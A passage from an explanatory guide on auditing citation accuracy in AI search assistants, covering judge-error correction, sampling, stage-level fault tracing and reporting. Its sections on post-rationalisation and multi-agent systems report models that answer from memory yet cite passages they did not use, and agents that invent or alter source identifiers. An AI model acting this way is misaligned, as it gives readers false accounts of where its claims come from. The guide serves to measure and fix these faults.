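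Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every cited page. This raises the support rate because misplaced citations pass, but it can also lower the rate because a claim supported by its own source can fail if another cited page contradicts it. Their judge found conflicting sources for 1.4% of claims and counted those claims as unsupported. Neither audit measured the net effect. Agnoli and colleagues have published their data, so someone could measure it by checking every statement against all the pages cited in the same overview.

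The definition of support differed too. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if their judge labelled the support "vague", which it did for 4.4% of claims. Their instructions give an example of vague support in which the claim is that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system, but the source mentions only "several hardware upgrades". A stricter auditor would call that claim unsupported, because the source doesn't mention the camera. Counting only "clear" support would lower the share of supported claims from 89.0% to 84.6%.

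Finally, the judges made opposite mistakes. Both teams compared 100 verdicts with human ones. HallOumi was too strict in 16 of its 19 disagreements with people, while Grok was too lenient in both of its disagreements. These comparisons make it possible to estimate how much each judge's errors changed the result.

### Labelling a sample by hand

To measure a judge's errors, an auditor has people label a sample of the claims it judged. They should use the same rules, pages and unit as the judge, but they shouldn't see its verdicts.

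Evidence for hiding the verdicts comes from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation tested systems that write cited answers from retrieved passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and NIST's human assessors graded the first citation in each sentence, as giving full, partial or no support.

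GPT-4o's grades matched the assessors' 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see the model's grade. The two conditions used different questions, which may explain part of the increase, but some of it probably came from assessors deferring to the model. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges a similar weakness because its labelling form showed the judge's verdict.

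The labellers also need every page the judge read. In Xu's check, people compared each claim with the sources the judge had matched to it. Someone who sees only those sources can't tell whether another cited page supports the claim.

Human assessors make mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 cases in which GPT-4o and a NIST assessor had disagreed. In the cases that assessors had graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. In one case, the assessor found no support for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave those ages. Assessors sometimes overlooked facts in the middle or at the end of a passage, and may sometimes have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made errors, such as labeling a passage as partial support when it shared only a theme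 with the sentence.

That result depends on one person's reading, and the three sets of labels differed widely. Among the disputed cases, the NIST assessors labeled 47% "no support", the new judge labeled 50% "full support", and GPT-4o labeled about half "partial support". A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but this is weak confirmation because two models can share the same faults.

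It's best to have two people label each claim separately and then settle their differences, as Xu and colleagues did. Agnoli and colleagues had one coder label 60 statements and another label a different 40, so their data can't show how often the coders would have agreed. Some of HallOumi's 19 apparent errors may have been the coders' mistakes.

### Agreement beyond chance

A high rate of agreement can be misleading when most claims have support. If people find support for 90% of claims, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time without catching a single error. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

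Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The judge that accepts everything scores 0. These are the counts from Agnoli's 100 statements:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People: unsupported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
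| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The observed agreement is 81%. By chance, the two would agree in 51.4% of cases (0.67 × 0.54 for "supported" plus 0.33 × 0.46 for "unsupported"). Kappa is (0.81 − 0.514) ÷ (1 − 0.514), or 0.61. The totals Thakur and colleagues published imply a kappa of only about 0.33 between GPT-4o and the assessors working from scratch.

Kappa can also be low when agreement is high but one label is much more common than the others. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between a model and human assessors but a kappa of 0.50. The same verdicts score 0.85 on AC1, a measure that is less sensitive to uneven label frequencies. An auditor should publish the table of counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

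A kappa between human annotators doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 between their two human annotators, which suggests that the labelling rules were clear.

### Correcting the measured rate

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too generous. Two other figures do:

- Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts. For HallOumi, it is 51 ÷ 67, or 76.1%.
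- Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects. For HallOumi, it is 30 ÷ 33, or 90.9%.

The measured support rate combines the supported claims that the judge accepts with the unsupported ones it accepts by mistake:

Measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this to find the true rate:

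Corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With Agnoli's figures, it gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 0.567.

Working forwards confirms the result. If 567 of 1,000 statements have support, HallOumi would accept about 432 of them and wrongly accept about 39 of the other 433. The total is 471, which matches the measured rate of 47.1%.

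With these error rates, HallOumi would understate support for systems whose true support rate is above about 28% and overstate it for systems below that. A true rate of 10% would appear as 16%.

Judge errors also make groups look more alike than they are. Agnoli and colleagues found support for 52.2% of statements on the least complex questions and 46.3% on the most complex, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. If HallOumi had the same error rates in both groups, the true gap would be 5.9 ÷ 0.670, or 8.8 points.

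### Why the interval is wide

The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, although HallOumi judged 12,175 statements. The main reason is that only 100 of those statements had human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that separates the sources of uncertainty:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

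Here, p is the measured rate, n the number of statements judged, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Of the hand-labelled statements, a have support and b do not.

| Source of uncertainty | Number of statements | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 12,175 | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 67 | 64% |
| Specificity | 33 | 34% |

This formula gives an interval of about 46% to 68%, close to the published one. Narrowing it would take more hand-labelled statements, since having HallOumi judge a million more would have little effect.

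The final division by 0.670 makes every error about 1.5 times as large. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the divisor would be 0.2 and every error would be five times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases.

The same 100 labels can produce other estimates. One is the share of those statements that people found supported, which was 67%. Another method adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts to the measured rate. HallOumi accepted 54% of the sample, 13 points less than people did, so this method raises the estimate from 47.1% to 60.1%.

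| Method | Estimated support | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 67% | 57–75% |
| Measured rate plus average difference | 60% | 52–68% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 57% | 45–69% |

The first two methods require a labelled sample with the same share of supported claims as the full set, apart from chance differences. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen doesn't need this if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the full set. It is therefore safer for an old set of labels or a sample chosen for its difficult cases. For a random sample from the audit itself, the average difference may give a narrower interval, as it does here.

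### Sampling by label

A random sample may contain very few claims with the rarer labels. Xu and colleagues used five labels, and a random 100 claims would have included about 85 "clear" verdicts but only three "incorrect" ones. They therefore checked 20 verdicts for each label.

| Label | Meaning | Share of all claims | Correct in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source directly supports the claim | 84.6% | 19 of 20 |
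| Vague | A source supports it in broader terms | 4.4% | 19 of 20 |
| Ambiguous | The sources conflict | 1.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts it | 2.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Omitted | No source mentions it | 7.0% | 20 of 20 |

People agreed with the judge on all 60 of the failures they checked, so most of the 11.0% of claims it labeled unsupported probably were. The check provides much less evidence about failures the judge missed. People found one error among 20 "clear" verdicts, or 5%, and at that rate more than 4,100 of all the claims labeled "clear" would be mislabeled. If none of those claims had support, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to 15.3%.

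One error in 20 is also compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 25%. With this uncertainty alone, the unsupported share could be anywhere from 11% to 32%. It would stay at 11% if all the errors among "clear" verdicts were claims that should have been labelled "vague", since both labels count as support.

Sampling by label can also make a judge look better at finding failures than it is. Suppose both of Grok's errors were unsupported claims that it missed. The sample would then contain 62 unsupported claims, of which Grok caught 60, or 97%. But the "clear" and "vague" labels cover 89.0% of all claims, so a 5% error rate within those labels would mean Grok missed unsupported claims equal to 4.4% of the full set. It would have caught another 11.0%, and so found only 71% of the unsupported claims. An auditor who samples by label has to weight each label by its share of all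 claims before calculating sensitivity or specificity.

It would be better to check more verdicts with the common label, for example 200 "clear" verdicts and 25 of each other kind. If 10 of the 200 were unsupported, the estimate would still be about 15%, but the range due to errors in "clear" verdicts would narrow to roughly 13–19%.

Judge errors may explain about a third of the gap between the two audits of Google. The measured shares of unsupported claims are 11.0% and 52.9%, a gap of 42 points. Correcting for judge errors gives estimates of 15.3% (range 11–32%) and 43.3% (range 31–55%), which narrows the gap to 28 points. The ranges barely overlap, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from differences in the questions, the units and the choice of pages, but separating these effects would require running both methods on the same overviews.

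### When a correction fails

The correction can give impossible results when it relies on very few labels. In one part of *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, only three labelled items were missing from the catalogue, so specificity was estimated from those three. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

Correcting the measured rate also can't help when a judge reports no failures. This happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that check conversations with automated transaction agents. If a judge misses most failures, a result of zero doesn't show that failures are rare.

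The same study used a sensitivity figure for patterns of failure to correct a rate for single turns in a conversation. These units differ, so its corrected rates are only rough illustrations. Likewise, an auditor can't use a judge's sensitivity on sentences to correct a rate for paragraphs.

A single correction for several systems assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. Its error rate may differ if, for instance, one system writes longer sentences or cites harder documents. The auditor should label a sample from each system and compare the judge's errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made this comparison because its judge came from the same company as one of the models it assessed. The judge's net error was almost identical for that company's model and the others.

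### Rankings and rates

A judge that makes many individual errors can still rank systems well. At TREC 2024, the rankings from GPT-4o and the human assessors had a Kendall's tau correlation above 0.79, where 1 means the same order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-OSS 120B, which ordered the systems much as people did, although its scores for individual questions varied more.

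A judge can rank systems well and still get their support rates wrong. In the from-scratch part of the 2024 comparison by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 46% of the citations as fully supported, while people rated 41% that way. When partial support is included, the rates were 82% and 65%. A company may be able to use such a judge without correction to find out which of two assistants cites better, if the difference between them is large, but it would need to correct a support rate before publishing it.

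### How many claims to label

If an auditor has time to label only a few hundred claims, it may be better to estimate the rate from those labels alone, without the model judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a judge with a Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate. The judge's sensitivity and specificity both need to be above about 85% if the true support rate is 50%, and above about 93% if it is 90%.

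The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen claims people would have to label by hand to estimate a true rate of 57% to within five percentage points, if the model judges about 12,000 claims.

| Method | Hand labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 380 |
| HallOumi with a correction | 500 |
| A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity | 95 |

Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. An auditor could therefore start with about 100 human labels, use them to estimate the judge's accuracy, and then decide whether to use the judge in measuring the rate of citation errors. A judge that isn't accurate enough for this can still help find individual citations for a person to check.

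These numbers assume that claims fail independently, but claims in the same answer often fail together because they rely on the same pages. In Xu's audit, the average overview had 13 claims. If 11% of claims failed independently, about 22% of overviews of that length would contain no unsupported claims. The actual share for all overviews was 41.9%. Differences in length may explain some of the gap, but 64 overviews also had no supported claims.

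A standard way to allow for correlation between claims in the same answer is to multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation. Suppose an auditor checks 12 claims in each of 100 answers and r is 0.2. The multiplier is 3.2, so the 1,200 claims give the same precision as 375 independent ones. If 11% of the claims are unsupported, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.8 to 3.2 percentage points. For the same amount of labelling, checking one or two claims from each of many answers usually gives a more precise estimate than checking many claims from each of a few.

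The interval should also reflect the grouping. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which estimates how often reviewers of the same scientific paper raise similar points, had a classifier compare 65,704 pairs of comments. These came from only 82 papers, so the researchers resampled whole papers instead of pairs. A citation audit can do the same with answers:

1. Draw answers at random from the audit, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the claims in each.
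2. Calculate the measured support rate for this new set.
3. Redraw the hand-labelled sample in the same way and recalculate sensitivity and specificity.
4. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction and record the result.
5. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Repeated questions are another kind of grouping. About a quarter of the distinct searches in Xu's audit came up on more than one date, so the researchers recalculated their results with equal weight for each distinct search. The support rate changed by only 0.14 points. If the change had been large, resampling whole questions, with all their answers, would have been better.

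## Finding where a failure arose

An error rate shows how often an assistant cites badly, but not which part of the assistant to fix. In the parental leave example, the assistant claims that leave is at full pay and cites the payroll guide, which doesn't cover pay during leave. At least four faults could have produced that citation.

| What went wrong | Test | Result that points to this fault |
|---|---|---|
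| The search missed the leave policy, and the model guessed | Add the policy by hand and ask again | The answer and citation are now right |
| The model misread the policy | Read the policy text that the model received | It gives half pay |
| The model took "full pay" from the policy but cited the guide | Search all the retrieved documents for support | The policy supports the claim |
| A later step changed the link | Compare the references before and after each step | The draft cites the policy, but the final answer cites the guide |

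The last three tests are a sensible place to start because they need only saved records. Adding a document means running the system again. Answers vary between runs, so the auditor should ask the question several times with the document and several times without it. If the answer is still wrong with the document added, the auditor can supply that document alone. An improvement would suggest that the other documents had interfered with the model's use of this one.

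The auditor needs a log of the search queries, the retrieved passages and every draft. A company can usually record these for its own assistant, but someone testing a public search tool often sees only the answer and the sources it cites.

### Tracing wrong answers to a stage

If adding the right document fixes the answer, something went wrong before the model started writing. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 kinds of error across four stages: splitting documents into passages, retrieving some of them, reranking those with a second model, and writing an answer from the best ones.

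In one of their examples, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage with the answer because that passage refers only to "the country", and the sentence that names the Philippines ended up in a different passage. The remedy is to split the document differently, even though this looks like a search failure.

A poor search query can also cause the failure. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates misdirected searches, such as those that named the wrong company or were too vague, from sensible searches that failed to return the evidence. This distinction is useful for systems that write their own queries.

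Leung and colleagues use a rule that works backwards from the answer:

1. If the model received enough of the relevant passages, the fault lies in the writing.
2. If the search found them but the reranker dropped them, the fault lies in the reranking.
3. If the passages from the right document lack the key concepts in the question, the fault lies in the splitting.
4. Otherwise, the fault lies in the retrieval.

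The rule requires a known right answer and a known source for it. Even with both, its results matched the researchers' judgment of which stage had failed for only 57.8% of 377 wrong answers. The most common mismatch was an error that the researchers attributed to retrieval but the rule classified as a writing error. An auditor should treat the rule's result for a single answer as a suggestion.

The totals were still useful. Of 832 wrong answers to 3,108 English questions, the rule attributed 33% to writing, 31% to retrieval, 29% to splitting and 7% to reranking. After the researchers split the documents by sentence and gave the model more passages, wrong answers fell to 534. Errors attributed to splitting or retrieval fell from 501 to 218, while those attributed to writing rose from 272 to 288. This is roughly what we would expect if the rule had identified the right stages to fix.

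A citation audit needs two more categories, one for citation errors and one for faults in the document collection. None of the 16 kinds of error is specific to citations, so a right answer with the wrong source attached wouldn't appear in the results. The researchers also left out faults in the collection. If a company never added its 2026 leave policy to the collection, no change to the search or the model would produce a citation to it.

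### Right answer, wrong citation

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes response failures from citation failures. In a response failure, no combination of the available documents supports the answer, so no citation could fix it. In a citation failure, the answer is valid but the cited documents don't contain all the evidence for it.

Their example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure and requires a new answer. Giving the right date but citing an unrelated document instead of the one about the capital is a citation failure, which doesn't require a new answer.

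To study citation failures separately, the researchers built a test set called CiteControl. Every question has a known answer and known evidence, so they didn't need a model to judge support. Each comes with about 20 documents. The questions vary in two ways:

- The evidence may be in one document, in a chain of documents like the two about Kinshasa, or in separate facts that the model has to combine, such as the dates of two events.
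- The answer may appear word for word in a document, or the reader may have to infer it.

The researchers tested 18 models. The table covers three of them and shows the average share of the necessary documents that each model cited, counting only the questions it answered correctly.

| Evidence | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document containing the answer word for word | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
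| One document supporting a yes-or-no answer | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| A chain of two to four documents | 87.0% | 76.1% | 54.3% |
| News articles, with a chain or two dates to combine | 93.8% | 81.4% | 61.6% |

The models did almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, so inference alone caused little trouble. They struggled when an answer required several documents. They usually cited the document that contained the final answer but often left out the earlier ones in the chain. In the Kinshasa example, a model making this mistake would cite the report of the coup but not the page that identifies the capital.

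Leaving out wrong answers sometimes changed the results a lot. For chains of documents, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the necessary evidence across all questions but 76.1% when its answer was right. An audit that reported only the first figure would make the model look worse at citing than it is, because some of the evidence it failed to cite was for questions it answered wrongly.

### Using the model's attention

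As a language model generates each word, it gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of the preceding text. Software can add up the attention each document received and cite the documents with the highest totals, instead of asking the model to write its citations.

Buchmann and Gurevych compared the two approaches on six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used CiteControl and two harder tasks, answering questions about scientific papers and summarising government reports. On the harder tasks, attention-based citation improved the share of supported statements by an average of at least 10% relative to written citations. On CiteControl, however, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B did better with written citations. Attention-based citation worked less well when the answer was short and didn't appear word for word in the evidence.

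Combining written citations, attention and an ordinary search for matching documents gave the highest average score for all six models. Each method could find documents the others missed. For example, the search used the question as well as the answer, which helped it find earlier documents in a chain.

A company that runs an open model could use this method to repair citations. Outsiders usually can't, because commercial services don't reveal attention weights. The experiment tested whether attention weights could be used to find documents that support the answer, but not whether those documents caused the model to give it.

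### Answers from memory with a source attached

A system that looks for sources after writing its answer can't have based the answer on them. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models which cite as they write sometimes answer from their training too, then attach a retrieved passage that seems to match. They call this post-rationalisation.

A study reported in December 2024 tested Command R+, a model designed to cite retrieved documents. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was chosen at random, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

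The paper describes this result as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, but the test measured how often planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it, not how often post-rationalisation happens in ordinary answers. The model may have taken its answer from the right passage and gone wrong only when choosing what to cite. It could also cite several documents for one statement, so it may have added the new citation without dropping the old one.

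Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with tighter controls. They used Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents trained from it, and allowed only one citation per sentence. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

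Planting four words in an uncited passage moved 9–15% of Qwen2.5-7B's citations on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The agents, whose training had rewarded correct answers but not correct citations, did no better. All four models received the same passages, so the results don't reflect differences between search systems. Those differences may explain much of the variation between providers in CITETRACE.

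The researchers also checked what happened without the planted words. When they planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, 79–90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere. All the original answers had cited it too, so this high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. The researchers also point out that the planted passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it could be following its instructions.

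Changing a fact in the documents is a more direct test of whether the model relies on them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number, usually a date, in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the model gave the new number, it had used the passages, and if it kept the original, they counted the claim as coming from memory. In one case, the model repeated the edited passages' date of 1967 for the first iPhone. In another, a model kept the correct date of 1037 for the founding of the Seljuk Empire while citing passages that now said 1866.

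Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory by this measure. The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of those claims, about as often as they did to claims from the passages. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines the same problem in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

Two details matter when copying this method. The researchers first edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original date in a heading. When they corrected this and discarded cases where the question gave the date, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change also affected the rate, which was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so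 small changes give a fairer test.

Removing the documents and checking whether the model can still answer doesn't show whether it relied on its own knowledge when it had them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values with no documents, but in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passages when it had them.

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a cited page supports a claim can't detect that the model answered from memory. That is true when the page supports the claim anyway, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The edited passages contradicted the dates the model remembered, so a good judge should have detected the contradiction. The entailment models they used as judges did no better than chance, which mostly shows that those models are bad at checking dates.

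Both later tests used open models with at most 15 billion parameters, so current commercial models could behave differently. A company can test its own assistant by changing "12 weeks" to "13 weeks" throughout a private copy of its leave policy. If the assistant still answers "12 weeks", it may also keep giving the old figure after the policy really changes.

### Systems made of several agents

Research tools often divide the work among several AI agents. One searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim or its citation can go wrong at any handover between them.

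Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each agent's output with the material that agent received. This separates an agent's own mistakes from those it inherited. They sort the mistakes into four types:

- Hallucination: the material doesn't fully support the sentence.
- Reliance on uncited input: the material supports the sentence, but the agent needed parts that had no citation.
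- Uncited output: the agent had cited material but gave no citation.
- Insufficient citations: the agent left out some of the citations the sentence needed.

They applied the method to three open-source research systems. These are the results for three of the agents in Nvidia's AI-Q.

| Agent | Sampled sentences with mistakes | Share of errors in the final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, when summarising results | 62.0% | 0.4% |
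| Researcher, which writes notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator, which assembles the report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator made mistakes less often than the other two agents but accounted for most of the errors that reached the reader. Many of the other agents' mistakes never made it into the report. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest concerned citations.

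The method also raises the orchestrator's share of failures because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent whose own work contains a mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the failure to the orchestrator. Leung and colleagues' annotators instead chose the earliest faulty stage. An auditor should record every faulty step, because fixing only one may leave the claim wrong.

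The labels are reasonably reliable. On 50 sentences, they matched human annotators' labels for whether there was a mistake and its type 76% of the time. The paper then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The other replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the sources, since only 3.8% of sampled extracts had problems.

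Each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the extracts. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so those gains could be partly due to chance. Both changes are easy to make and didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the reports.

An extra agent can also corrupt the references themselves. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems, all using the same underlying model, on 185 legal questions. To cite a retrieved passage, a system had to copy the passage's identifier exactly. The table shows the share of answers that were right, the share that were right and had only valid identifiers, and the second share recalculated ignoring formatting errors.

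| System | Right answer | Valid identifiers too | Format faults forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | 57.3% | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| Researcher and writer, built with CrewAI | 58.4% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Plan, draft, review and rewrite, built with LangGraph | 51.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% |
| GANDR, a drafter and a critic | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |

In the CrewAI system, the first agent passed on the names of legal doctrines as if they were identifiers, and the second agent cited these nonexistent passages in the correct format. The LangGraph system added suffixes and brackets to real identifiers, and its review step approved them. In the system that made only one call to the model, most of the invalid citations were just badly formatted. Accepting badly formatted citations brought that system within about one percentage point of its share of right answers, but left the CrewAI system 24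 points short and the LangGraph system 13 points short.

Qian and colleagues ran CrewAI and LangGraph with their default designs, so carefully configured versions might do better. GANDR's higher score doesn't show that adding a critic solves the problem, because the first draft became the final answer in 98.6% of runs. The higher score probably came mostly from the instructions given to the drafter.

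Software can catch invented and altered identifiers by comparing each identifier with the list of retrieved passages after every step. The check should also cover internal references. In MS-Agent, another system that Hirsch and colleagues tested, some citations in the final reports pointed to an agent's notes, which readers cannot open.

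## Reporting the result and what it means for readers

In the parental leave example, the cited pages support four of the six claims (67%). Only one claim (17%), the one about the HR portal, has no fault. Both figures are correct, but an employee who relied on the answer would probably care more about the second.

A table with a row for each kind of failure gives readers both figures and shows the company what to fix.

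| Result | Claims | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| No citation, or a dead link | 0 of 6 | Nothing |
| Unsupported | 1 of 6 | Find a source for full pay or remove the claim |
| Partially supported | 1 of 6 | Add the condition about a year's service |
| Wrong version | 1 of 6 | Check the 12 weeks against the 2026 policy and cite that |
| Unsuitable source | 1 of 6 | Replace the forum post with an HR document |
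| One-sided | 1 of 6 | Add the 60-day notice period |
| No fault | 1 of 6 | Nothing |

The rows add up to six because no claim here has two faults. In a real audit, one claim can appear in several rows, so the auditor has to count the claims with no fault directly rather than work out their share by subtraction.

Reporting only the support row can leave out many failed citations. In the CITETRACE data, 19.8% of citations failed only on the suitability of the source. The figures in *Verified Misguidance* imply that about 23% of all citations matched their source well enough to pass but failed another check.

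### When one score is enough

Averaging several failure rates can make very different systems look alike. In CITETRACE, the failure rates for fidelity and suitability average 25% for GPT-5 and 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5 mainly needed to report its sources more accurately, while Claude Haiku 4.5 needed better sources.

A single score is still useful for tracking one system from month to month or for setting a minimum standard before a release. The share of claims with no fault is better than an average because its meaning is plain. However, adding a check can lower this share but never raise it, so scores from two audits are comparable only if both used the same checks.

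### Weighting failures by harm

An auditor can weight each claim by the harm it would do if it were wrong, then divide the weight of the failed claims by the total weight of all claims. A wrong claim about pay, which could leave a family short of money for months, would then count for more than a wrong web address for the HR portal, which wastes a few minutes. The table applies two possible weighting scales to the parental leave answer.

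| Claim | What could happen if it is wrong | Scale of 1, 3 and 10 | Scale of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks' leave | The employee plans the wrong length of leave | 3 | 2 |
| All staff qualify | The employee plans leave they can't take | 10 | 3 |
| Full pay | The employee budgets for money that never comes | 10 | 3 |
| Leave can be split | The employee has to rearrange the leave | 3 | 2 |
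| 30 days' notice | The employee gives notice too late | 3 | 2 |
| HR portal | The employee applies in the wrong place | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 30 | 13 |

The claims about eligibility and pay fail the support test. They make up 33% of the claims, but 67% of the weight on the first scale and 46% on the second. Because the choice of scale changes the result so much, the auditor should set the weights before grading and publish the unweighted counts too.

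People who know the field should set the weights. For example, Agnoli and colleagues used physicians' criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer loses eight points if it recommends taking a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing a dose.

Listing the most dangerous errors in advance and checking for each one also helps. Of the Google overviews, 93.4% passed a general check for factual errors. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. One such claim was that a patient should have blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

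### From citations to answers

People read whole answers, so an audit should also report how many answers contain at least one failure. If a share f of citations fail and the failures are independent, the share of answers with at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here, n is the number of citations in each answer. If 10% of citations fail, an answer with eight citations has a 57% chance of containing at least one that fails.

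| Citations in the answer | 5% fail | 10% fail | 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 76% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 94% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 99% |

Failures are rarely independent, however. With eight citations per answer and a 10% citation failure rate, the share of answers with at least one failed citation could be as low as 10%, if every citation in those answers failed, or as high as 80%, if no answer had more than one failure. The auditor should therefore count these answers directly instead of calculating their share from the citation failure rate.

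Across the ten models in CITETRACE, between 71.3% (Claude Haiku) and 96.1% (Grok's reasoning model) of answers had at least one citation that failed on alignment, suitability or fidelity. Claude Haiku averaged 5.3 citations per answer, and Grok's reasoning model averaged 9.0.

The effect of clustering is visible in Claude Sonnet's figures. Only 13.1% of its citations failed on fidelity, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one fidelity failure. The formula predicts about 83%. Differences in the number of citations per answer may explain some of the gap.

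The abstract of *Verified Misguidance* describes the highest figure as "up to 96% of users", but the researchers counted answers. Someone who asks several questions is more likely to encounter a failure than someone who asks one. The figure also includes milder faults, such as citing a blog for a true claim.

A count of answers with citation failures favours systems that write short answers or include few citations. Comparing answers with similar numbers of citations is fairer. In CITETRACE, fidelity failures affected 33.7% of citations in answers with one to five citations and 28.2% in answers with more than 20. Suitability failures rose from 22.4% to 31.7% between the same two groups.

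### Journalists' judgements of whole answers

People can also grade each answer as a whole. The largest example is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 news questions in May and June 2025.

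The journalists rated each answer on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, significant inaccuracies in 20% and a serious lack of context in 14%. 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue.

This 31% is a share of answers, so it isn't comparable with a failure rate for claims. If each answer had ten claims and each claim failed independently, a failure rate of less than 4% per claim would be enough for 31% of answers to contain at least one failure.

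The average also hides a large difference between the assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%.

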